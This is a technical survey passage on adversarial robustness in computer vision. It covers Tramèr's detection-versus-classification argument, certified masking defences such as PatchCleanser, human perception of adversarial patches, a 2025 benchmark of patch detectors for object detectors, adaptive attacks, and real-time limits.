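Most of Tramèr's verdict still holds against these records. The ImageNet claim of 76% at 10/255 implies a classifier with 76% robust accuracy at 5/255, and today's best reaches 62.12% at the easier budget of 4/255. The CIFAR-10 claims of 81% at 20/255 and 90% at an L2 budget of 1.7 also imply more robustness than today's best classifiers have. But today's best ImageNet model probably exceeds the 68% at 1/255 implied by the claim of 68% at 2/255. The leaderboard has no L2 results above 0.5, so it cannot be used to update the comparison of 75% with 30%.

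Progress may also be close to a limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data and extrapolated the results to predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed roughly one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted.

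### Does it matter that the constructed classifier is too slow?

The classifier constructed in the theorem is impractical because step 2 searches a space with thousands of dimensions for an image that a neural network accepts, and no known method does this reliably. A good attack detector might therefore exist even if no practical classifier is equally robust.

Tramèr replies that even a slow classifier of that quality would be surprising, because robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial task that robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the failures come from generalizing poorly to new images. Tramèr's construction adds no training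 data and uses its extra computation only after training.

Later work supports part of this reply. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that larger models did not bring proportionate gains in robustness. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, so computation matters too. They estimate that even with unlimited data, matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. However, these results all concern training computation, which Tramèr's construction does not use.

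In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) found that detecting attacks and correcting for them are equivalent for classification, but not for generative tasks, in which one input can have many valid answers. In an extended version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a generative task on which a defence that computes more after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model trained with the same resources. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and a task built for the purpose, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of photographs.

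Experiments on models that answer questions about images suggest the same. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from modest extra computation when the model is run, though mostly on smaller models and only when training had prepared the model to benefit.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied Tramèr's idea in practice. Its system can reject images, and it learns from the unlabelled test images before labelling them. On CIFAR-10 it reached 73.9% accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier in the paper's comparison. Because the system may reject altered images, the fairer comparison is with an ordinary classifier at 4/255, and Tramèr had listed one with 79%. The improvement is useful, but it is not evidence that rejection gives an advantage beyond the factor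 of two in perturbation size.

The objection therefore has some force. Extra computation at the time of use can help in principle, and nobody has proved that it cannot help with images. But anyone who reports an attack detector far beyond Tramèr's limit is implicitly claiming that extra computation brings a large gain, and should be able to explain how.

### Guarantees against small perturbations

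A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, so a stronger attack cannot lower its score. The standard one for L2 perturbations is randomised smoothing, which, as the review *Auto-ART* (2026) notes, Cohen and colleagues established. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, no perturbation with an L2 length below

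$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 90%, $R$ is about 0.64. The guarantee works because a small perturbation barely changes the range of noisy images that the classifier sees. In practice, the defender estimates $p$ from a sample, so there is a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

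Certified results are also the cleanest test of Tramèr's factor of two, because weak attacks can't inflate them. For L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr found had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified rejecting classifier had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. Researchers had developed the two systems separately, yet their results were within two percentage points of what the theorem predicts.

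### Why the proof does not cover patches

People usually measure a patch by the size of the region it covers, and that measure violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one patch changes pixels 1 and 2 in a row of ten, and another then changes pixels 9 and 10. Each patch has size 2, so the triangle inequality would require that a single patch of size 4 or less could make both changes. But the smallest single patch that could do so covers all ten pixels.

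Tramèr's search fails for the same reason. It would start from a patched image and go through every image that differs from it by one more patch. Some of these images differ from the original in two separate places, so a guarantee against single patches does not cover them.

The argument works if distance is counted in patches instead of pixels. If the attacker changes one patch, any image one patch away from the attacked image is at most two patches away from the original. A detector that rejects every two-patch attack would therefore yield a classifier that is robust to one patch. This doesn't help a defender whose detector handles only one patch, but a similar doubling appears in practical defences.

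### Detecting a patch by covering it

Covering a patch prevents it from affecting the classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can cover one part of the image after another with a blank square, called a mask, and classify each masked view.

Let $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ be masks, written here as grids with a 0 wherever the mask covers a pixel and a 1 elsewhere. Choose them so that every allowed patch lies entirely under at least one mask. Suppose that the classifier $F$ gives the correct label $y$ to all $k$ masked views of a clean image $x$:

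$$F(x \odot m_i) = y \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, k.$$

If an attacker adds a patch anywhere in $x$, producing $x'$, some mask $m_j$ covers the patch completely, so $x' \odot m_j$ is identical to $x \odot m_j$ and still gets the label $y$. The attacker can control the other views but not this one, so the views can never all agree on a wrong label. The defender accepts a label only if all the views agree and otherwise raises an alarm. Every patch attack on this image therefore either fails or sets off the alarm, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

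*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack detector built on this principle. For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of up to 5 × 5, they moved a 7 × 7 mask across the image one pixel at a time, producing 22 × 22 = 484 views. The mask is two pixels wider and taller than a 5 × 5 patch, so it hides the patch completely in nine neighbouring views, which form a 3 × 3 block.

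Their simplest rule raises an alarm when all nine views in one block agree on a label and all nine in another block agree on a different one. A single error on a clean digit therefore does not cause a false alarm. A fuller version averages the classifier's confidence over each block, ignoring the lowest of the nine scores. The operator can adjust the threshold for that average to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

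Moving the mask one pixel at a time would require too many views on a larger image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reduces the number by using a wider mask and larger steps. If a patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and the mask moves $s$ pixels at a time, the mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide to guarantee that one of its positions covers the whole patch. A patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With steps of 33 pixels, a mask 64 pixels wide needs only six positions in each direction. The resulting 36 masks cover all 37,249 places where the patch could be, but each hides about 8% of the image.

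### Recovering the label takes two masks

An alarm warns the operator that the image is suspect but doesn't identify what is in the image. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can set off the alarm every time, which matters in a car with no human driver to take over. Xiang and colleagues therefore designed PatchCleanser to return the correct label instead of an alarm.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a banana "toaster". The method works in two rounds, with invented results here for 36 masks.

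1. The defender classifies the 36 views with one mask each. Of these, 34 give "toaster", one gives "lamp" and one, in which the mask covers the sticker, gives "banana".
2. The labels disagree, so the defender examines the views that differ from the majority. To the "lamp" view, the defender adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. One of these covers the sticker and gives "banana". The labels disagree again, so the defender discards "lamp".
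3. The defender does the same with the "banana" view. The sticker is already covered, so all 36 views give "banana", and the defender returns that label.

If all the views agree in the first round, the defender returns their label at once. If no minority label survives the second round, the defender returns the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues proved that this procedure always returns the correct label if the classifier gets the clean image right under every pair of masks. There are three ways it could return a wrong label, and each is impossible:

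- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch.
- A wrong minority label cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch.
- A wrong majority label cannot win by default, because the view with the patch covered is then in the minority and stays correct under every second mask.

To certify an image for detection, the defender checks $k$ views of the clean image. To certify it for recovery, the defender checks every pair of masks. The order of the masks doesn't matter, and a pair may use the same mask twice, so the number of views is

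$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

For $k$ = 36 this is 666. The larger number also makes the condition harder to meet. If the classifier got each view right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 36 views right for 70% of images, but all 666 right for only about one in 800. Real errors cluster on difficult images, so the actual gap is much smaller.

| Guarantee | What the classifier must get right | Views to check | Certified on ImageNet, 2% patch |
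|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the patch or give the correct label | Every view with one mask | 36 | 74.3% |
| Always give the correct label | Every view with two masks | 666 | 62.1% |

For patches, certified detection is easier than certified classification, by about 12 percentage points in Xiang and colleagues' comparison of their method with Minority Reports. An image that passes the test for certified classification always passes the one for certified detection, because applying the same mask twice is the same as applying it once.

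PatchCleanser correctly labeled 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures, compared with about 55% for earlier certified classifiers. Those classifiers relied on networks with small receptive fields, in which each feature depends on only a small part of the picture, whereas PatchCleanser's masking works with any image classifier.

### Newer certified results

Later researchers have mostly kept the two-mask test and improved the classifier or the choice of masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) proposes training on masked pictures so that the classifier passes the test more often. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets users trade certified accuracy against computation, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the guarantee to classifiers that give a picture several labels. *CertMask* (2025), which aims for optimal mask coverage, still treats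 PatchCleanser as the leading method to beat.

Training classifiers on masked images can help greatly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports tests on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified almost nothing with normally trained classifiers, because they often mislabelled masked signs.

| Classifier | Certified, normal training | Certified, mask-aware training | Accuracy under a computed patch, mask-aware training |
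|---|---|---|---|
| Wide convolutional network | 1.7% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The new training lowered accuracy on clean signs by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The figures in the last column are higher than the certified figures partly because a certificate covers the worst possible patch, and partly because these patches targeted the undefended model. An attacker who targeted the whole defence might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified figure. With normal training, PatchCleanser did slightly worse under these patches than no defence at all. The tests used 2,000 images and digital patches, with one training run per setting.

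Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, by checking the views of clean images whose correct labels are known. In use, the defender has neither a clean copy of the image nor its label, so Xiang and colleagues do not guarantee the answer for any individual picture. *MRCert* (2026) is a first attempt to provide such a guarantee, with a masking defence that can certify the recovered label of an image that already contains a patch.

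### What the masking guarantee assumes

The guarantee normally covers one square patch anywhere in the image, up to a size the defender chooses in advance. McCoyd and colleagues note that other shapes are possible if the defender knows them beforehand. The guarantee doesn't apply to a larger patch, because every mask may leave part of it uncovered.

Larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the image. Brown and colleagues' early universal patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in most tests, which is a square 71 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, each mask would have to be 96 pixels wide and would hide 18% of the image, and two masks could hide 37%. Many objects would then be hard to recognise, which helps explain why most certified results are for patches covering 1% to 3% of the image.

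A second patch causes a similar problem, because one mask may cover only one of the two patches. Xiang and colleagues also analyse this case. The defender can treat each pair of masks as a single mask. With 36 masks, certifying detection then takes 666 views instead of 36, and certifying recovery takes 66,711, one for each combination of up to four masks.

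## Why are visible patches hard for a machine to detect?

Visible patches are hard for a machine to detect because it has no direct way to check whether something belongs in a scene. It can measure sharp edges, dense texture or unusual activity inside a network, but posters, stickers and printed clothes can produce all of these too. There may also be any number of patches, of any size or shape, anywhere in the image. Some defences still restore much of the accuracy lost to patches, mainly when the attacker has not planned for those defences.

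### Do people notice patches?

People easily find conspicuous patches when asked to look. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) asked people to mark which images in sets of 20 had a synthetic patch. Across 102 answer sheets, people marked 93.6% of the images with Brown and colleagues' kind of patch and 89.9% of those with a PS-GAN patch. They marked only 37.0% of the images with the paper's own patches, which a generator had matched to the background. Some of those marks were probably guesses, because people also marked 12.2% of the natural images.

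A patch can be even fainter. *IAP* (2025) reports a test in which 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and attacked images side by side. They picked out 94.5% of the ordinary patches but only 4.2% of the patches designed to be invisible.

Nobody has asked passers-by in the street to look for anything, so it matters more whether a patch seems out of place. The 130 participants in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) judged ordinary patches "natural and realistic" 19.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% for attacks disguised in natural styles. Some of the 114 participants in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) ranked its naturalistic patches as more natural than real images.

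*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested pictures that object detectors label as traffic signs. Of 121 people, 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, and only 21% thought it showed a real sign. The attack made commercial cars display a false sign in 97% of test drives. Wang and colleagues had not tried this kind of attack on their four cars.

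Even people who notice a pattern may not treat it as a danger. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested a road patch with dirt-like marks, designed to mislead a system that keeps a car in its lane. Without mentioning attacks, the researchers showed 100 people with driving experience pictures of the approaching patch and asked them to imagine that the system was steering. Even with the most visible marks, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the attack took effect. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), 80% to 85% of people watching simulated drives did not notice shadows designed to mislead a similar system. Neither study tested an image classifier, but both suggest that a supervising driver is weak protection against a visible attack.

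### Why a confident classifier raises no alarm

An ordinary classifier has no label for something that does not belong in the image. An effective patch also makes the classifier confident in the wrong label, so checking for low confidence is a poor way to detect patches.

In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) compared three attack detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using patches 4 to 8 pixels wide. One detector used the probability of the top label, and another used a statistic of the classifier's internal activity. The third, their own, subtracted a smoothed copy of the image from the original and gave the remaining fine detail to a small network.

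| Largest change inside the patch | AUC, top label's probability | AUC, internal activity | AUC, fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 88.9% | 81.1% | 93.4% |
| 64/255 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 99.95% |
| No limit | 46.4% | 63.7% | 99.99% |

The first two methods became less accurate as the patch became more visible. With no limit on the patch, detection based on the top label's probability did slightly worse than guessing. A defence against faint perturbations may therefore be of little use against patches. Detection based on fine detail gave excellent results, but these attackers did not know about the detector.

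A defence also has many places to search. In an image of 416 × 416 pixels, a single square patch between 20 and 100 pixels wide has about 10.4 million possible combinations of size and position. Most defences therefore use a cue to guess where the patch is.

| Family | Cue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing or masking | Sharp differences between neighbouring pixels | The attacker can make a smoother patch |
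| Entropy or over-activation | Dense texture or very strong internal activity | Natural textures share the cue, and a large patch can spread its effect |
| Trained outlining network | Resemblance to patches used in training | New patches may look different |
| Generative model | Regions that the model cannot reproduce | Naturalistic patches may be easy to reproduce |

### Sharp edges and how attackers removed them

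The method in *Local Gradients Smoothing* darkens parts of the image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. If $g(x)$ measures those differences on a scale from 0 to 1, the defended image is

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda g(x)),$$

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a pixel value of 0.8 becomes 0.08 where $g$ is 0.9, but 0.72 where $g$ is 0.1. A noisy patch almost disappears, while a clear sky hardly changes. Lettering on a sign and a checked shirt also have sharp edges, so the method can damage them too.

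Another early defence, digital watermarking, uses the gradient of the classifier's loss instead. It masks regions where many entries of this gradient are large, since the classifier is probably responding to the patch. A real object can cause the same response, so defences of this kind wrongly flag many clean images, as *Jujutsu* (2021) points out.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested both defences on ImageNet classifiers. They first used a standard attack, which roughly reproduced the published results, and then an attack that took the defence into account. The table gives the classifiers' remaining accuracy.

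| Patch width | Smoothing, attacker unaware | Smoothing, attacker aware | Watermarking, attacker unaware | Watermarking, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

To defeat smoothing, Chiang and colleagues included it when they computed the attack's gradient. Watermarking was harder to include because its masking step has no usable gradient. They ran that step normally when classifying the image, but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This approximation was good enough to defeat watermarking, even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners.

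Arvinte and colleagues' attack detector held up better against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker fooled the classifier without setting off the alarm in 32% of attempts. But when the attacker tried 40 patch positions on each image, at least one worked for 87.8% of images. With the detector at its default setting, even an attacker who knew nothing about it could find a position that escaped the alarm on 92% of images. A stricter setting lowered that to about half, but then 17% of clean images set off the alarm.

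### Entropy and over-activation

Entropy measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. A window of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 256 equally common values has 8 bits. A defence called Jedi maps the entropy across the image, uses a network to complete the outline of each suspicious region and fills the region in. Foliage and gravel can also have high entropy, so a threshold low enough to catch every patch will probably catch some of them as well.

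Other defences measure activity inside the network. One of them, Yu and colleagues' clipping method, shortens the unusually long feature vectors that patches tend to produce. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the object detector Faster R-CNN with patches of different sizes. At the standard size, average precision for detecting people stayed above 53 even when the attacker designed the patch to evade clipping, compared with 37 without the defence. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide, clipping no longer helped.

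The earlier example of a classifier with 49 feature positions suggests why a patch's size matters. A patch covering nine positions leaves 40 for the banana, so it has to add about 4.4 to the "toaster" score at each position it covers. A patch covering 20 leaves only 29 for the banana and has to add about 1.5 at each. A larger patch can therefore change the classifier's answer without causing extreme activity at any position.

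### Learning what patches look like

Defenders can also train a network on examples of patches. SAC outlines the patch, completes its shape and removes it, while NAPGuard draws a box around it. These defences can locate familiar patches precisely, but an attacker can make one unlike any in the training set.

To measure how well attack detectors handle unfamiliar patches, Kumar and Agarwal trained each detector on a single patch made for image classifiers. They then tested it either on new images with the same patch or on images with nine other patches. The best system for familiar patches was about 99% accurate. The best for unfamiliar ones averaged 80% on images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 77% on ImageNet. Adding camera-like noise to the test images lowered accuracy on unfamiliar patches by another 5 to 6 points. Accuracy also depended on which patch was used for training,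 and the best training patches gave about 85%.

Generative models need no example patches because they learn what ordinary images look like. NutNet passes each block of an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses the block and rebuilds it, and flags badly rebuilt blocks as suspicious. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Either may flag a harmless but unusual object. Either may also miss a naturalistic patch, because such a patch comes from a generator and another generative model may reproduce it easily.

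### The 2025 benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested these defences on different patches and models, which made the results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, and applied these to photographs to produce 94,000 images.

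The main test covered nine defences without mathematical guarantees, against patches that hide people from object detectors. The attackers knew the object detector but had not designed their patches to evade the defence. The table gives the AP for people, averaged over all attacks and object detectors, and the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Cue or method | Average AP | Lowest AP |
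|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Regions that differ from their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Trained to locate patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local gradients smoothing | Sharp edges | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Trained to locate patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
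| Zmask | Over-activation | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three defences used quite different methods, and the two generative ones finished first and last. Smoothing came fourth, five years after Chiang and colleagues broke it on image classifiers. The main test did not include attackers who planned for smoothing, so smoothing's high score shows only that ordinary patches still tend to have sharp edges.

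Results also varied between object detectors. Under attack and without a defence, the transformer-based DDETR scored only 4.6, and PAD raised this to 66.9. YOLOv7 still scored 65.1 without a defence, and NutNet lowered this slightly, to 63.7. A defence can do more harm than a weak patch if it removes useful parts of the image.

Adding patches made less difference than might be expected. In a separate test on YOLOv3, NutNet's score fell from 87 with one patch to 82 with three. Two certified defences scored about 69 with one or two patches, so their guarantees came with considerably lower average performance.

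### Finding the patch is only half the task

NAPGuard located patches most accurately in the benchmark, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the overlap between the true patch and the defence's mask by the total area the two cover. If a patch has 100 pixels and the mask covers 60 of them plus 40 pixels outside it, the accuracy is 60/140, or 43%.

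Against Thys and colleagues' person-hiding patch, NAPGuard's overlap was 65% and NutNet's was 21%, but their AP scores were similar, at 74 and 72. Covering part of a patch can be enough to stop the attack. An accurate mask may also have limited benefit, because removing the patch does not restore what was underneath. Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate but harder to defend against.

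Blacking out a patch can leave part of the object hidden, depending on where the patch is. A sticker beside a banana can be blacked out without hiding the banana. But a patch on someone's chest covers part of the person, and even Bayer and colleagues' plain grey squares made people harder to detect.

A black mask can also cause new mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that black filling generally worked, but *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which two object detectors still labelled the blacked-out area as an object when the attack was meant to create a false one.

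DISPATCH, which came out a month after the benchmark, replaces suspicious regions with newly generated content. It works as follows.

1. Divide the image into a 32 × 32 grid of squares, coloured alternately like a chessboard.
2. Have a diffusion model regenerate all the white squares from the surrounding black ones, then regenerate the black squares from the original white ones.
3. Combine the new squares into a complete image and measure how much each pixel has changed.
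4. Smooth these differences and sort the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
5. Keep the original pixels in the second group and use the regenerated ones in the first.

The sorting step always produces two groups, so the method replaces some pixels even in a clean image. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the new content is plausible, and precision on their clean images rose slightly, from 93.9 to 95.1. One likely reason is that the diffusion model and the object detectors were trained on the same collection of photographs. But plausible content can still be wrong. For example, if a patch covers the number on a speed limit sign, no generator can reliably recover the original number.

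Across three person-hiding attacks and three object detectors, precision was 68.6 without a defence, 87.2 with PAD and 89.3 with DISPATCH. For patches meant to create any false object, DISPATCH lowered the attack success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%, almost the same as the 25.0% with NutNet.

### Do the defences work on printed patches?

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone in 540 frames. They varied the viewing angle, the brightness and the distance, which ranged from 3 to 9 metres. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 to 85. The defences struggled most when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch straight on, with scores 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences.

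Most defences that did well on digital patches also did well on printed ones, but PAD did worse than many of the others. It found and removed the patches, but it often removed people too, because a person stands out from the background for many of the same reasons a patch does. The object detector's task was to find people, so removing them made its results worse.

Ma and colleagues tested a 12-inch printed patch attached to a person, using 600 frames from indoor and outdoor videos. The table gives the share of frames in which the patch hid the person from YOLOv3.

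| Defence | Indoors | Outdoors, in light | Outdoors, in shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| NutNet | 24% | 23% | 27% |
| PAD | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| DISPATCH | 20% | 17% | 26% |

A person counted as found only if YOLOv3 detected them with more than 90% confidence, so a lower threshold would have meant fewer missed people. All three defences helped greatly, but PAD's results were again inconsistent.

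### Why naturalistic patches escape detection

Naturalistic patches do less damage to an undefended object detector than ordinary patches, but most defences undo little of that damage. Zheng and colleagues compared three ordinary kinds of patch with two naturalistic ones, GNAP and DM-NAP (the method from "Diffusion to Confusion"). The table gives AP without a defence and the points each defence added.

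| Patch | No defence | SAC | Adyolo | DIFFender | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 33.9 | +18.5 | +23.5 | +17.7 | +40.5 | +38.4 | +34.5 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | +12.2 | +19.7 | +11.0 | +42.6 | +31.5 | +37.0 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | +14.3 | +19.9 | +15.6 | +23.8 | +35.8 | +28.4 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −6.0 | +7.8 | +7.0 | +9.7 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +10.1 | +13.4 |

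The gains against GNAP are small partly because it lowers the detector's score less, which leaves less for a defence to recover. If an object detector scores 90 on clean images, a defence can add at most about 17 points against GNAP but 56 against Thys and colleagues' patch. Ma and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison because they include YOLOv3's score on clean images, which was 91.0. Thys and colleagues' patch lowered that score by 41.2 points, and a naturalistic patch made with a GAN lowered it by 20.3. The next table shows how much of each loss the defences recovered.

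| Defence | Share of loss recovered, ordinary patch | Share of loss recovered, naturalistic patch |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 20% | None |
| Jedi | 61% | 26% |
| NutNet | 75% | 19% |
| PAD | 76% | 55% |
| DISPATCH | 98% | 66% |

Every defence recovered a smaller share against the naturalistic patch, so limited room for improvement does not fully explain the difference. But disguising a patch does not necessarily help the attacker. With NutNet in place, Zheng and colleagues' object detectors scored about 81 against each of the two naturalistic patches and 68 against the conspicuous T-SEA patch, which therefore still did more harm. A disguise is more useful against people, or against a defence such as SAC that hardly responds to it.

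### High frequencies or unfamiliar data?

Earlier work, including NAPGuard, explained the problem in terms of high frequencies, meaning fine detail and sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. It held that fine detail stands out in ordinary patches but blends in with the surroundings in naturalistic ones.

Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in both kinds of patch and found little difference. They proposed that naturalistic patches are hard to detect because they come from a different data distribution, that is, they look unlike the patches that defences usually encounter. To test this, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a network extracts from them:

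$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b - 2(\Sigma_a \Sigma_b)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here μ is the average of the features in each set, Σ describes how they vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. By this measure, the ordinary patches were similar to one another and the naturalistic ones were further away.

This explanation fits the defences trained on patches particularly well. SAC's masks overlapped ordinary patches by 21% to 32%, but overlapped GNAP by less than 0.1% and DM-NAP by 1.3%. The explanation fits NutNet less well, because NutNet's overlap with GNAP was 39%, higher than its overlap with two of the three ordinary patches.

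Retraining the defences on part of the benchmark's large collection also helped. NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP rose from 71 to 86, and SAC's from 69 to 76. Against AdvCloak, a kind of patch not in the new training set, SAC improved from 4 to 71, but Adyolo only from 18 to 22. The defences clearly learned to recognise some features of naturalistic patches. But retraining helped against ordinary patches as well, so the gains are better evidence that varied training data helps than that this explanation is correct.

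Frequencies probably still matter for some defences. When Arvinte and colleagues' unaware attacker also kept the change inside the patch small, the share of attacks detected fell from 98.6% to 85.6%. *AdvSerial* (2026), a printed attack on object detectors that find pedestrians, reports that NAPGuard flagged more than 350 of 525 real images for each of several earlier attacks. *AdvSerial* places the seams in its own pattern where they cause the least disturbance inside the network, to avoid the sharp features that NAPGuard responds to. Making a patch unfamiliar and making it smooth may be two separate ways to escape detection.

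### Attackers who plan for the defence

Zheng and colleagues also designed patches to evade individual defences, many of which then did much worse. SAC was easy to bypass, and adding a smoothness term to the attack made local gradients smoothing less effective. Jedi and Zmask held up better, although their average scores were low to begin with. Reducing a patch's entropy or activations to evade these two defences also tends to weaken the attack.

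PAD and DIFFender were relatively robust because PAD's large, complex segmentation model and DIFFender's random process make it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients. Relying on this difficulty is less reassuring than relying on a cue that the patch needs in order to work. The dropout-based attack detector also relied on randomness, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it with a better attack.

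In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported a more severe test than the benchmark. They designed one pattern to fool several defended versions of Faster R-CNN at once, printed it on cloth and made a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle while a camera recorded them. The clothes hid the wearer from the detector in 96.1% of images with no defence and in more than 64.8% with each of nine defences, including SAC, NAPGuard, local gradients smoothing and Jedi.

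Jedi's failure suggests that a whole outfit can defeat even a defense that relies on a cue that is hard to avoid with a small patch. The nine defenses tested did not include NutNet, PAD or DIFFender. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the clothes look natural, so a guard might well notice someone wearing them.

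## What does real-time operation add to the detection problem?

An attack detector that does well on a folder of test images can be unusable on a live camera. A live system has only milliseconds to check each frame, and it checks so many frames that even a low error rate produces frequent errors. It also has to act on an alarm while the scene is still changing.

### The time available for one frame

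At 30 frames per second, the system has 33 milliseconds to resize each frame, run its model and check for an attack before the next frame arrives. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image classifier ResNet-50 took 18 milliseconds per image on a laptop with a fast graphics processor, which leaves 15 milliseconds for everything else. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, the same classifier took 72 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit even without a defence.

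Some checks for faint perturbations add little computation. A score based on the classifier's own confidence adds almost none, and the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far adds about one more run of a network the size of the classifier. Defences against patches usually take longer because they have to search the image. The table gives four of the running times that Zheng and colleagues measured in their benchmark of defences for object detectors, with the average precision for detecting people on clean images. Without a defence, that precision was 92.7.

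| Defence | Time per image | Frames arriving in that time | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 44 ms | 1.3 | 92.7 |
| Adyolo | 62 ms | 1.9 | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 2.1 | 89.4 |
| PAD | About 30 s | About 900 | 91.4 |

None of the four finishes within 33 milliseconds. NutNet and PAD restored almost the same precision under attack, but PAD took about 400 times as long. Running times also depend on the machine and the images. Ma and colleagues, for example, measured more than a minute per image for PAD. Their own method, DISPATCH, took 0.32 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor, and they recommend it for work such as reviewing surveillance video after an event.

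The last column matters more in live use than in a benchmark, because nearly every frame is clean and the defence lowers precision all day. In Zheng and colleagues' supplement, DIFFender and local gradients smoothing caused the largest average losses, both lowering precision to about 86.6. On one object detector, DDETR, DIFFender lowered precision from 92.2 to 76.3 with no attacker present.

### A defence built for small computers

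PatchBlock runs on a computer's ordinary processor and leaves the graphics processor free for the model. It cleans each image in three stages.

1. It cuts the image into chunks with a sliding window 50 pixels wide.
2. It measures how strongly each chunk's pixel values depend on those of its neighbours, and picks out the most unusual chunks.
3. It simplifies those chunks and puts them back into the image.

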